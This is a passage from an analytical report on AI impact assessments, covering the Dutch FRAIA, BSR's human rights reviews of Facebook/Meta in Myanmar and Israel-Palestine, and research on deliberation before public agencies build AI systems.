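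The Netherlands has tried a fuller form of assessment. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. The government resigned in January 2021 over a separate scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly states that the SyRI ruling ultimately led to the resignation.

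Later that year, researchers at Utrecht University produced an assessment for the interior ministry, known as IAMA in Dutch and FRAIA in English. A team of officials with different expertise works through it in discussion. They begin with why they want an algorithm, then cover its data, its workings and how staff will use the output. The last part has seven steps:

1. Identify the fundamental rights that the algorithm affects.
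2. Check for specific legislation on those rights.
3. Judge how seriously the algorithm would infringe them.
4. State the aims it serves.
5. Ask whether it would achieve those aims.
6. Ask whether a less intrusive method would work.
7. Decide whether the aims justify the infringement.

In the sixth step, officials must consider alternatives, which Article 27 does not require. In the housing office, they would have to explain why a points list would not be enough. The assessment also suggests involving citizens' panels or interest groups at some stages, though officials can complete it without them.

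In 2022, after the benefits scandal, the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion calling for a compulsory assessment before public bodies use algorithms to make decisions about people. A motion is not a law, so the assessment remained voluntary. Public bodies can list the assessments they have done in the national algorithm register, where outsiders can see that a discussion took place but not necessarily what anybody said. Finding out whether these discussions have protected anyone would require tracking the same algorithms once they were in use.

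### Is a weak duty better than none?

Critics of legal templates fear that deployers will treat them as a box-ticking exercise. Hollanek and colleagues worked on this problem as a team of British-based academics and developers at an Italian AI company. The developers had found that compliance experts write checklists that are tedious to complete and use language other departments cannot interpret, so staff bypass or underestimate important decisions. The team responded with a web-based toolkit for the AI Act that adds engagement with stakeholders and guidance on complaints. It is aimed mainly at product managers, who can pass each task to the right colleague. The toolkit may produce better answers, but only from companies that choose to do more than the law requires.

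The usual reply is that few organisations would assess anything without a legal duty. No study cited here measures this directly, but there is indirect evidence. The commercial practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues surveyed often left out groups they expected their systems to affect. DPIAs, by contrast, have become much more common, which Wairimu and colleagues attribute to the EU's data protection law. Their study also suggests that many DPIAs neglect the people they are supposed to protect, so a duty seems to increase the number of assessments without ensuring that they are good.

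Even a poor assessment has some value, because it leaves a record. If the housing office wrote in 2028 that its software posed no risk to people with limited command of the language, an applicant's lawyer could ask what that was based on. Without an assessment, the office could say that it had never considered the matter. However, the applicant would first have to find a lawyer, who would then have to obtain the assessment.

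Eguiluz and colleagues make a broader case for regulation by pointing to aviation. In 1959, flights in the US and Canada had roughly one fatal crash for every 25,000 departures. The odds in the US or EU are now about 1 in 29 million, and they give much of the credit to safety rules. Better engines and navigation must have helped too, but the comparison is also useful because investigators study every fatal crash, so the industry learns when its safety paperwork was wrong. Deployers of high-risk AI must also report serious incidents, but these can be much harder to notice than a plane crash. For example, a family may wait an extra winter for a home because of a misread form and never find out about the error.

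## What did human rights assessments of Facebook find and miss?

Facebook commissioned human rights impact assessments years before the EU wrote fundamental rights impact assessments into law. The company, renamed Meta in October 2021, uses machine learning to rank posts in each user's News Feed and to look for posts that may break its rules. The public can read the full Myanmar assessment and a ten-page report on Israel and Palestine, but only a summary of the India assessment.

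### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

Latonero and Agarwal report that only about 1% of Myanmar's population used the internet before the country opened its telecoms market in 2013. By 2018, around 20 million of its roughly 50 million people used Facebook, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* (2018), by the consultancy BSR. Most phones came with the app installed, and shops often set up customers' accounts. For most users, Facebook was the internet and their main source of news. Facebook had no staff or office in the country.

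The Rohingya, a Muslim minority living mainly in Myanmar's Rakhine state, had no citizenship and no vote. In 2016 and 2017 government forces carried out "clearance operations" against them, and more than 650,000 fled the country after a military-led campaign of killing, rape and arson. Officials used Facebook to justify the campaign, for example with pictures that supposedly showed Rohingya people burning their own homes.

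UN investigators later studied 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017 to establish the military's role in the campaign (Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook*, 2024). They found a network whose pages often posted identical material, sometimes within minutes of each other. The pages were posting while Rohingya villages burned, according to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024).

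An earlier UN fact-finding mission reported in August and September 2018. Its main finding was that genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity had taken place (Irving 2018, *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’*). The mission also called Facebook's response to online hatred "slow and ineffective" (Jamieson and Whittaker 2018, *U.N. blasts Facebook for being 'slow' to act on Rohingya 'genocide'*).

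The mission was more careful about cause and effect than some headlines. Its chairman had told reporters in March that social media played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). In its final report, the mission called the role significant and found that hate speech had helped create a climate in which people were more receptive to incitement. The mission did not measure how much of the violence came from Facebook posts, and asked for an independent investigation of that question.

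Activists and the UN repeatedly warned Facebook. According to Latonero and Agarwal, local activists travelled to its California headquarters several times between 2015 and 2017 and compared the posts to the radio broadcasts that incited killings in Rwanda. The Intercept's *Facebook Brushed Off the UN Five Separate Times Over Calls for Murder* (2018) describes how the company failed to act when the UN reported threats against a human rights worker.

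### What BSR did and found

From May to September 2018, BSR interviewed Facebook staff, read company documents and consulted around 60 affected people and stakeholders, including activists, charities, start-ups, government representatives and foreign investors. It kept their names confidential for their safety. BSR staff visited Myanmar twice, once independently and once to join dialogues that Facebook managed. Most Rohingya had fled Myanmar by then, and BSR does not state whether any of the 60 were Rohingya.

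BSR put security first among the affected rights, ahead of privacy, freedom of expression, children's rights and non-discrimination. The order of the other four varies within the report, so it means little. BSR described severity in words instead of scores, and separately judged how closely Facebook was involved. The table summarises four of its judgements.

| Right | How severe | Facebook's involvement |
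|---|---|---|
| Security | Lives are at risk, and removing a post may come too late | Directly linked |
| Freedom of expression | Less severe than security, and Facebook can often restore a post | Contributes when it removes posts by mistake; linked to government restrictions |
| Privacy | Can endanger vulnerable people, and a leak may be permanent | Directly linked |
| Non-discrimination | Can lead to violence against vulnerable groups | Directly linked |

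The interviews revealed details that reading treaties would not have. Most local interviewees worried more about violence than about Facebook removing too much because, as one of them put it, "our proximity to offline harm is much greater". They considered the company's rules mostly adequate but badly enforced. Users in Myanmar tended to copy and paste posts instead of pressing "share", so deleting the original left the copies in place. Reviewers needed to see a whole conversation because a single comment could look harmless. Over 90% of phones used a local font system, Zawgyi, that garbled text written in the international standard, which made harmful posts harder to report.

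BSR made 29 recommendations. It said Facebook should build a team that understood Myanmar, remove more of the misinformation that could lead to violence, publish enforcement figures for the country and study how hate speech spread there. It also told Facebook to preserve deleted posts as evidence, adopt a human rights policy, assess other high-risk countries and plan for the 2020 elections. A few recommendations were commercial, such as exploring digital payments and an online marketplace. BSR classed these as opportunities to improve living standards, but they look out of place in an assessment that Facebook commissioned amid an outcry over mass killings.

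BSR stated the limits of its assessment. The assessment was neither an audit nor a fact-finding mission about violations in Myanmar, and BSR had not examined all of Facebook's data. BSR reviewed many of Facebook's policies, but its remit did not include judging whether they worked. Its priorities and recommendations focused on future harm, and it used past harm mainly to estimate how likely it was to recur.

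### The dispute over what was missing

Latonero and Agarwal argue that BSR's assessment of Facebook in Myanmar failed to examine the News Feed algorithm or connect Facebook's decisions to the long history of oppression of the Rohingya. They think any assessment of Myanmar should have begun with the Rohingya, but the body of BSR's report, which runs to about 60 pages, mentions them only twice.

BSR mentioned that software ranks the News Feed but did not examine how the ranking affected hateful posts. Latonero and Agarwal explain that the software favoured posts likely to attract comments, likes and attention, which can spread sensational falsehoods further. Douek (2018) makes the same criticism in *Facebook's Role in Myanmar* and notes that a former head of the News Feed team had acknowledged that the company's incentives could help spread hatred.

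Suppose a military page with 10,000 followers posts a false story about a Rohingya attack. If the News Feed shows it to another 200,000 people because the first readers left angry comments, Facebook's software has created most of the audience. If people mostly pass the story on in private messages, the ranking matters much less. Facebook had the records to distinguish these cases. Latonero and Agarwal have no such figures for Myanmar either, so they show that BSR skipped an important question but can't answer it themselves.

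Whether Facebook had contributed to the harm or was only directly linked to it could have changed what it owed the victims. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that has contributed to harm should provide or cooperate in a remedy, but one that is only directly linked to it does not have to provide a remedy itself. BSR concluded that Facebook was only directly linked to the harm from hate speech and incitement. It therefore recommended that Facebook help publicise any remedies that became available elsewhere, but not that it provide one.

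John Ruggie, who wrote the principles, took a stricter view of such cases. Latonero and Agarwal quote his argument that a company might get a serious case wrong once or twice, but became a contributor if it persistently refused to change. This argument is strong for the years before 2018 because Facebook had been warned repeatedly. BSR knew that activists had raised concerns since 2012 and advised Facebook not to be too defensive about this, but the warnings did not affect BSR's rating.

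The critics also made mistakes. Latonero and Agarwal state that BSR found no contribution to any harm, but it did find one in the mistaken removal of posts. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* says BSR never considered whether Facebook was directly linked to the harm, but that link was BSR's main finding on security. The article's stronger objection is that BSR looked to the future and barely dealt with the atrocities or with the UN mission's criticism of the company. It also points out that international judges convicted executives of a Rwandan radio station of inciting genocide. A company aware of that precedent would have reason to prefer an assessment of future risks.

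Latonero and Agarwal believe that an assessment before Facebook entered Myanmar would have revealed the danger. They are probably right, since the discrimination against the Rohingya and the laws restricting free speech were already well documented. But a website's entry into a country is less visible than a mine's. Facebook opened no office in Myanmar, and much of its growth there came from cheap phones and new mobile networks. To assess early, a company would need some other trigger, such as a certain number of users or a sudden rise in them.

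Douek judges the assessment more favourably. She finds its tone sympathetic to Facebook, but values its specific recommendations and its warnings about the elections and WhatsApp, because they meant Facebook could not later claim that nobody had foreseen these risks. BSR also wanted Facebook to plan for several futures, including one in which the military tried to gain more power, as it did when it seized power in February 2021.

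### What Facebook changed

Facebook published BSR's assessment in full on 5 November 2018, the evening before the US midterm elections. In the company's response, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, Warofka (2018) writes that BSR had concluded that Facebook was not doing enough before 2018. BSR's text contains no such conclusion. In the closest passage, BSR reports that many stakeholders, and Facebook itself, thought earlier efforts had fallen short.

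Facebook made some important changes before BSR had finished its assessment. In July 2018 it began to remove misinformation that could contribute to violence. In August it banned 20 people and organisations, including the head of the armed forces. BSR's work may have added to the pressure from the UN mission and the press.

By November Facebook had 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, up from about 60 in August. It had acted on around 64,000 pieces of hate speech in the third quarter and had found 63% of them before anyone reported them, compared with 13% at the end of 2017. Detection had improved, but these percentages cover only posts that Facebook acted on. If users had posted 640,000 pieces of hate speech, Facebook would have missed nine-tenths of them and could still have published the same 63% figure.

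In 2020 Facebook began giving UN investigators data it had preserved since 2018, as BSR had recommended. It also adopted the human rights policy it had been considering when it published the assessment. But none of the changes Warofka lists involved reviewing how the News Feed had affected the Rohingya.

More recently, Human Rights Myanmar monitored three platforms from August 2025 to July 2026 for its report *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*. It found 612 public posts that international law would allow or require a state to restrict, 232 of them on Facebook, and concluded that such hate speech persists there. The count cannot show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2018, because it depends on how many posts the monitors could find.

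### The review of Israel and Palestine

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to rocket attacks by Hamas and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing or hiding their posts. That September the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, called for an independent study of whether moderation in Arabic and Hebrew was biased.

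Meta again chose BSR, this time to assess its impacts in Israel and Palestine, and BSR worked from September 2021 to April 2022. Meta had wanted to start quickly, so BSR carried out a "rapid" exercise rather than a full HRIA. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) announced the results in Arabic, English and Hebrew, so many of the affected people could read them.

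This time BSR had data on moderation cases in Arabic and Hebrew, on decisions by people and by software, and on individual removals and account restrictions. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content. Meta's systems also flagged possible violations in Arabic at a significantly higher rate, partly because Meta had a classifier (software that sorts posts into categories) for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Meta seems to have left up posts that broke its rules more often in Hebrew than in Arabic.

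Arabic speakers could lose more posts by mistake than Hebrew speakers in at least two ways. Meta could check more of their posts. In a hypothetical example, Meta checks 600 posts per 10,000 Arabic-speaking users and 200 per 10,000 Hebrew-speaking users, and its reviewers wrongly remove 10% of the posts they check in each language. For every 10,000 users, Arabic speakers lose 60 posts by mistake and Hebrew speakers lose 20. Meta could also check the same number of posts per user in both groups but make more mistakes in Arabic.

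BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and that Meta may have sent posts to reviewers who spoke a different one. Cases rose up to tenfold on peak days, and the company had too few reviewers in both Arabic and Hebrew.

One error was easily traced to a contractor's employee, who copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites, from search results. Other errors lasted longer because a user whose post Meta wrongly removed could receive a "strike" that made the account harder to find, and the strike remained unless the user appealed.

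BSR concluded that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinians' rights to freedom of expression, assembly, political participation and non-discrimination. It found no intentional bias, but several cases of unintentional bias, in which neutral rules or processes affected some people differently. For instance, Meta banned praise of designated terrorist organisations, even for their work in government. Because Hamas governed Gaza, Palestinians could break this rule in ordinary political discussion.

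The review also covered harm to Jewish users and Israelis. Some posts incited violence against Israelis, and Meta wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts. Jewish organisations had recorded antisemitic posts that Meta failed to remove, but nobody could tell whether such posts had increased, because Meta did not count hate speech separately for each targeted group.

Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed the findings as proof that Meta's moderation was biased. A joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022) went further and described constant and deliberate censorship of Palestinians. BSR's evidence supports the claim of bias but not the claim that it was deliberate.

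BSR also had no figures for how often posts in each language actually broke the rules, so it could not work out a fair rate of removal. It considered Meta's data too unreliable to publish in detail, so readers learn that Arabic speakers fared worse but not by how much.

### What Meta accepted

BSR made 21 recommendations. In its response, Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part. It promised to study six and rejected one, which was to fund public research on how anti-terrorism law should apply to social media. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier and tightened control of the list of blocked terms. Meta added in a footnote that publishing the response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings or methods.

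In its final update, published in December 2025, Meta (2025) counts 16 recommendations as fully implemented and one as in progress, and plans no further action on the other four. Meta says it was already following four of the 16 before the review, and it uses "complete" even where it had promised to do only part of what BSR asked. The table shows the outcome of the five recommendations that were still open in mid-2024.

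| Recommendation | Response in 2022 | Status in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Study it | Complete, with a system launched in November 2024 |
| Add staff and resources for urgent reports from partner organisations and governments | Do part of it | Complete |
| Publish the number of government requests about posts that are legal but may break Meta's rules | Do it | In progress |
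| Tell users exactly how a post broke the rules | Do part of it | No further action |
| Track hate speech by target, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts | Study it | No further action |

The dialect system addresses one likely cause of the errors, although it came three and a half years after the crisis. Meta expects it to reduce mistakes but gives no error rates from before or after the launch. BSR had asked for extra staff to handle urgent reports, but the update describes only a clearer scope and better tools. Because Meta decided not to track hate speech by target, an assessor of the next crisis may again be unable to tell whether antisemitic or anti-Muslim posts have increased.

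### The India assessment

Meta hired a law firm, Foley Hoag, to assess its human rights impact in India, and included a short summary in its first annual human rights report in July 2022. In the summary, Meta acknowledged that other people could use its platforms to stir up hatred and violence. Civil society groups had accused the company of biased moderation in India, but the assessors reached no conclusion about whether the accusations were true.

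Meta has not published the full assessment. Withholding parts of such a document can protect critics of a government, who may be in danger if anyone can identify them. But BSR had protected its sources in Myanmar by leaving out their names, and still published the rest. From a summary alone, readers cannot check which questions the assessors asked or compare their recommendations with what Meta did next, as they can for Israel and Palestine.

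### Does it matter who pays?

Company funding is an obvious reason for suspicion. Facebook chose BSR, paid it, supplied much of its information and commented on the Myanmar report before BSR completed it. BSR also runs a network of more than 250 member companies, so it depends on good relations with business. After the report came out, BSR praised its client's "impressive commitment to transparency" in *Our human rights impact assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, a commentary on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre website. BSR kept editorial control, but this helps little if the assessor has already agreed not to investigate the past.

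However, funding alone cannot explain why the Myanmar assessment was so much milder than the later review, because the same company paid the same consultancy for both. Before the later review, the Oversight Board had publicly asked whether moderation was biased, so BSR could hardly avoid answering. Nobody had asked it a similar question about the News Feed in Myanmar. BSR also had internal data on moderation in 2021, and could compare Arabic with Hebrew. It may also be easier to tell a client that it lacks a Hebrew classifier than that it contributed to a genocide.

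Timing matters less in this comparison than the critics of the Myanmar assessment suggest, because both reviews came after the harm and the later one still traced specific errors to their causes. An earlier assessment of Myanmar might have saved lives, but even a late one could have examined what Facebook's software had done.

Investigators who work without company money are free to criticise the company but may lack its data. According to Opinio Juris, the UN mission asked Facebook for figures on hate speech in Myanmar and did not get them. An assessor appointed by a regulator or court, with a legal right to the company's data, could have both independence and access. Publishing the assessor's instructions before the work starts would be cheaper, and would let groups such as the Rohingya object if the instructions left out the most important question.

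Outsiders can also test some things without the company's help. Human Rights Myanmar spent a month watching each post it found to see whether Facebook would remove it unprompted. It then reported those still up and, where it could, appealed if Facebook rejected the report. This tests how the company responds to an ordinary user, which BSR's Myanmar assessment did not do. Outsiders cannot use this method to find out how many people the News Feed had shown the post to in the meantime.

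## How does deliberation before design decide whether to build a system?

Deliberation before design takes place while an organisation can still decide against a product. When BSR assessed Facebook in Myanmar, it was too late to ask whether the product should be there.

No standard procedure exists, but the toolkits and theories below share several steps. Participants state the problem without assuming that AI is the answer, list the alternatives and ask whose values count. They then test whether the system could work as claimed, set limits on its use, and decide whether to build it, change it or refuse it.

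### Starting from the problem

*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes what can happen when an agency skips these steps. A developer at a US public agency told the researchers that its leaders had asked for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any. The leaders seemed to see it as a "cool thing we could do", and the developer struggled to find out what problem they wanted to solve. The model would also have produced more cases than the agency could investigate.

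Suppose the managers of the benefits office from earlier examples make the same request, "We need AI to find fraud." They have already assumed that fraud is the problem and AI is the solution. If they instead say, "We pay some people more than the rules allow," staff can check how much the office overpays and why before choosing a solution. If most overpayments go to people who didn't know when to report a pay rise, a fraud detector would mainly flag people who made honest mistakes. The guidebook has two questions for this stage: what evidence shows that the problem exists, and what evidence suggests that technology could remedy it?

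The office then lists its options, including doing nothing.

| Option | What it might achieve | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | No new costs or errors | Overpaid claimants build up debts to the office |
| Rewrite the forms and letters | Fewer honest mistakes | Little effect on deliberate fraud |
| Hire more caseworkers | Earlier corrections, and a person to talk to | Higher salary costs every year |
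| Software that reminds people to report a change in pay | Fewer honest mistakes | Confusing or late reminders |
| Software that picks claimants to investigate | Some fraud found | Investigations of innocent people |

Machine learning can make someone a suspect only when agencies use it for decisions about individuals. An analyst told Kawakami and colleagues that agencies concentrate on these decisions, although machine learning could do plenty of other work for them.

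In *Ethical Toolkit*, the philosopher Vallor recommends that a team ask whose interests it has assumed without consulting those people. In her invented example, a company plans an app to help young autistic people in social situations. The designers realise that they have never asked whether autistic people want one. They invite activists and care professionals, and learn that several planned features rest on stereotypes. Public agencies can make the same mistake. One agency leader told Kawakami and colleagues that staff used to say the community informed their work, until they noticed that the people they heard from weren't necessarily the ones their decisions affected.

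### Could the system do what it promises?

A tool is valid if it does what its makers claim. *Recentering Validity Considerations through Early-Stage Deliberations Around AI and Policy Design* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2023) argues that organisations should discuss validity before anything else, because efforts to make a tool fairer or easier to explain often assume that it works.

Their main worry is that a model may not predict what its users need to know. Child welfare workers who screen reports have to judge whether a child is in immediate danger, but the usual models predict whether the child will eventually go into care. Doctors may need to know who is most ill now, while a model predicts who will cost the most later. The housing algorithm's reliance on emergency room visits was a similar mismatch.

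Statisticians cannot judge a tool's validity alone, because validity also depends on the law and on what staff will do with the output. A prediction that somebody will probably be overpaid next year may justify sending a reminder but not opening an investigation. Kawakami and colleagues therefore want policymakers, frontline workers, community members and developers to discuss the tool and the policy around it together. Their short position paper presents no new data, and they accept that deliberation may not be the best way to get people to take validity seriously.

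The benefits office can reject some of a supplier's claims by doing a simple calculation before it signs anything. Suppose the office has 10,000 claimants, 100 of whom are committing fraud. A supplier promises software that catches 80% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags only 5% of everyone else. The software would flag 80 fraudsters and 495 innocent people, so about six in seven of the people flagged would be innocent. If the office has time to investigate only 200 of them, chosen at random, it would find about 28 fraudsters and investigate about 172 innocent people.

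Michigan's unemployment agency used its fraud detection system, MiDAS, for more than two years before discovering that it was wrong in over 90% of the cases it flagged, according to Kawakami and colleagues' guidebook paper. By then, the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

Doubts about validity may also persuade managers who are unmoved by ethical objections. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 17 systems that their organisations had dropped or that the practitioners thought they should have. Problems in development, such as missing data or poor performance, contributed to 14 of the cases, and ethical concerns to only 3. One team planned software to identify high-risk labour operations at sea but dropped the project while still defining the task, because the team could not measure what it wanted to predict. In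 a separate case from a public database, the developers of a system for predicting criminality had the same problem but dropped the system only after building it.

The survey is small. Some systems also do harm by working as intended. Software that accurately identified claimants with irregular immigration status, for example, would pass any test of validity. For such cases, a useful question from the guidebook is what problems the tool would create elsewhere if it did its job perfectly.

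### Setting limits, and refusing

If a proposal survives these questions, the participants decide what the system must never do. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) includes a one-page charter that a city uses to authorise or reject an AI system for public space. The charter names an accountable official and lists forbidden uses, such as making decisions about individuals or later repurposing the system for something close to law enforcement. It also covers who takes part, what they can revise and how people can complain. The benefits office could write in its charter that the software may send reminders but may never stop a payment. If the managers object that this would make the software useless to them, the office learns that they wanted it for stopping payments.

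Deliberation can end in a decision to build the system, change the plan or refuse to build. Changing the plan might mean choosing the reminder software instead of the fraud detector. Refusal makes sense if the system cannot work, if a simpler option would do as well, or if no version of it would stay within the limits. Vallor calls a risk that should end a project a "no-go" risk. A team can agree on a list of these risks before it becomes attached to an idea.

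Refusing a system can also be a mistake. If the office turns down good reminder software, some claimants will run up debts that a text message would have prevented. Chappidi and Singh therefore treat the decision not to build as neither good nor bad in itself.

They recommend that organisations record what would make them reconsider an abandoned system, because such systems often return. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called Safe City and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Several of the surveyed practitioners expected to revive their own projects when they had more time or staff. A record of why a project was stopped would at least let a new manager see whether the original problem has gone away.

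Few organisations seem to decide in such an orderly way. Most practitioners in the survey reported no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead.

### Experts, staff and citizens

What a discussion can reveal depends on who takes part. Experts can judge the technical claims quickly. The Center for Public Sector AI's *AI Ready* (2024), a guide for evaluating early proposals from health and human services agencies, covers a proposal's value, technical feasibility, bias and responsible use. The organisation used the guide to evaluate entries to an open call in 2024, but this does not show that the guide changed which proposals won.

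Experts can also share blind spots. Vallor distinguishes groupthink, in which members of a close team stop considering other views, from a "bubble", in which they never had other views because their backgrounds are so similar. More discussion among the same people would not fix either problem. She advises teams to seek outside opinions at one or more stages.

Deliberation within an agency brings in the people who would have to use the system. They know which records are unreliable and which steps their colleagues skip. But a caseworker may not want to criticise a director's idea. One frontline worker told Kawakami and colleagues that attendance should be compulsory, because busy staff would otherwise stay away and the volunteers might not be typical. The worker also thought some colleagues would prefer to meet separately first and submit their concerns in writing. Both suggestions are sensible,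 but they take up working hours in offices that are often short of staff.

Experts and staff cannot say on citizens' behalf whether they accept a system's purpose. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop (2022)* proposes public deliberation on this question in contentious areas of policy, with an emphasis on pluralism. People may still disagree after deliberating. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) had 28 residents in Montréal rate and rank pictures of streets, partly in small groups. Discussion narrowed their disagreements on some criteria but did not remove them, and residents agreed less about social qualities such as inclusivity than about some visible features. Mushkani concludes that cities should document disagreement instead of treating it as noise in the data.

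The study suggests that a panel's majority vote can hide a lasting division, though it does not show how the residents, who were judging streets, would have decided on an AI system. If 18 of 20 citizens approve the fraud detector and the two who object are the only ones who have ever claimed benefits, the office should find out why they objected.

### The theory behind it

Responsible innovation, the movement in research policy mentioned at the start, provides much of the theory. In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described it as having four parts:

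- **Anticipation** means thinking systematically about what could happen, including effects nobody intends.
- **Reflexivity** means that the innovators examine their own assumptions and motives.
- **Inclusion** means bringing in the public and others with a stake in the result.
- **Responsiveness** means being able and willing to change course because of what they learn.

Responsiveness is the hardest to fake. A benefits office could do the first three by holding workshops on possible harms, reflecting on its own biases and listening to claimants, but it would waste everyone's time if it then bought the software it had chosen at the beginning, regardless of what it had learned.

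Alexander Buhmann and Christian Fieseler apply responsible innovation to AI and focus on why inclusion is difficult. Good deliberation needs informed participants, but AI systems are opaque, and experts know far more about them than citizens do. They propose spreading the discussion over several venues and making people from the AI industry responsible for contributing what they know to each. Independent statisticians might examine the fraud detector with the supplier's help, then explain its error rates to a panel of claimants, who would debate whether such errors are acceptable. This is more realistic than expecting claimants to study the model themselves. But it depends on suppliers being frank about weaknesses in products they want to sell, so a public body would do well to make disclosure a condition of bidding.

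Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, connect this kind of deliberation with participatory design. They start from four values in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights: dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity. Stakeholders turn each value into norms, which are properties the technology should have, and turn each norm into design requirements. In one example, stakeholders decide that privacy requires informed consent, confidentiality and a right to have data erased. Informed consent then requires the system to ask for explicit permission, and confidentiality requires a type of encryption that allows computing on data without decrypting it.

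Each lower level exists "for the sake of" the one above it, so anyone can ask what a requirement is for. One level does not follow logically from another, and people in another setting might interpret privacy differently. In the benefits office, claimants might say that dignity means nobody loses income before they have a chance to explain. The requirement would be that a caseworker phones them before any payment stops. If the office cannot afford the calls, it knows which value it would give up by going ahead.

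Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat rights as moral values rather than existing law, so the requirements can go further than the law, but a claimant cannot rely on a values diagram in court. They also ask which parts of an activity a machine should take over. For example, a university might want software to advise students on their courses. The software could match courses to grades, but a human adviser also gets to know students, suggests unfamiliar subjects and supports them when they are anxious. A proposal that described advising only as matching would make the software look like a complete replacement for the adviser.

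### What the studies tested

The Situate AI Guidebook is the most developed procedure for public agencies. To develop it, Kawakami and colleagues approached 19 US agencies, and four took part. Between November 2022 and June 2023 they worked with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and eleven advocates from three community groups. Participants proposed questions that an agency should discuss before going ahead with an AI tool. They saw other people's questions only after proposing their own, so that earlier suggestions would not influence them.

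The result was 132 questions: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on society and law, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on running the system after launch. That is too many to discuss in one meeting, so the researchers shortlisted some. Even the 19 recommended questions on goals would get only about six minutes each in a two-hour workshop.

The process has four stages. First, a facilitator chooses the topics and invites people. The group then discusses its selected questions. Next, the facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, the remaining tasks and the main counter-arguments. Finally, the agency publishes the report, collects comments and explains what it will do about them. The researchers first planned to require consensus, but participants considered this impractical because staff have different values. Recording the counter-arguments seems better, since a forced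 consensus would probably favour whoever is most senior.

Community advocates helped write the guidebook's questions, but this version is meant for discussions among agency staff. The advocates wanted to join the workshops themselves, and asked for pay, several ways to contribute and news of the outcome. Kawakami and colleagues had not tested whether the guidebook improves decisions, but the agencies planned to explore that in pilots.

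In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 people in the US whether a particular use of AI should be developed. They recruited participants through Prolific, with similar numbers from five ethnic categories and two age groups. Each person read about a general-purpose AI much like current chatbots and a more powerful one five to ten years away, suggested tasks for both, and picked the task that AI would change most. They then described the benefits of developing that use, the harms if people misused it or it worked badly, and the harms and benefits of never developing it. Finally, they decided whether it should be developed. The whole process typically took 25 minutes.

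Of the participants, 83% said yes and 17% said no. These figures are weak evidence of public support for any real system, because people were judging ideas they had thought of themselves. Their reasons are more useful. When asked what would be good about not developing a use, 26% mentioned less dependence on technology and 18% mentioned job security. Of two participants who considered similar help with buying groceries, one was in favour and the other was against it because shopping makes people "go outside and interact in society".

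Mun and colleagues put the ratings on a common scale and estimated how strongly each was associated with a decision in favour of developing a use. The expected harm of *not* developing the use was the strongest predictor of the decision.

| What participants rated | Association with a yes |
|---|---|
| Harm of not developing | 0.27 |
| Benefit of developing | 0.16 |
| Harm of developing, through misuse | −0.08 (could be chance) |
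| Harm of developing, through poor performance | −0.12 (could be chance) |
| Benefit of not developing | −0.20 |

An assessment that lists only a system's risks would therefore miss much of what people's verdicts depended on. But participants answered the questions about not developing the system just before giving their verdicts, which may have made those questions more influential, and Mun and colleagues acknowledge that the order could have affected the answers. Participants also reflected on the decision alone, without having to respond to anyone who disagreed, so the study was closer to a survey that could inform a deliberation than to a deliberation.

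*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit meant to help professional designers think about harm while they are still coming up with ideas. It has a library of eight things AI can do, such as forecast or detect, and 24 cards that pair a human value with possible harms. In the first test, 30 designers watched videos of the library and cards. On average, they rated the toolkit's usefulness at 6.47 out of 7 and their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57.

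Most of the 30 were put off by having to leave their usual design software for a separate website. Twenty-one also disliked the sliders for scoring a concept on each value, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers dropped the scores, moved the toolkit into a program that designers already use, and added a map for placing ideas between two competing values. They then observed and interviewed 12 designers, and report that the new version helped the designers reflect on values and anticipate harms.

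The high ratings came from people who had seen the toolkit but not yet used it, and the study did not involve anyone whom the designers' products might harm. The map also helps designers compare AI concepts, so they can easily move from asking whether to build a system to asking which one to build. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Making the Right Thing*, likewise found that participants in commercial settings could identify low-risk, high-benefit ideas early, which is useful once a company has decided to do something with AI.

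None of these studies shows that deliberation changed a real decision about whether to build a system, partly because early refusals leave few traces. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents. Organisations had dropped 85% of them after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage, but systems that are never built rarely cause incidents that the database could record. To find out whether deliberation changes these decisions, researchers would have to follow many proposals from the first meeting, ideally with some agencies using a guidebook and others keeping to their usual process.

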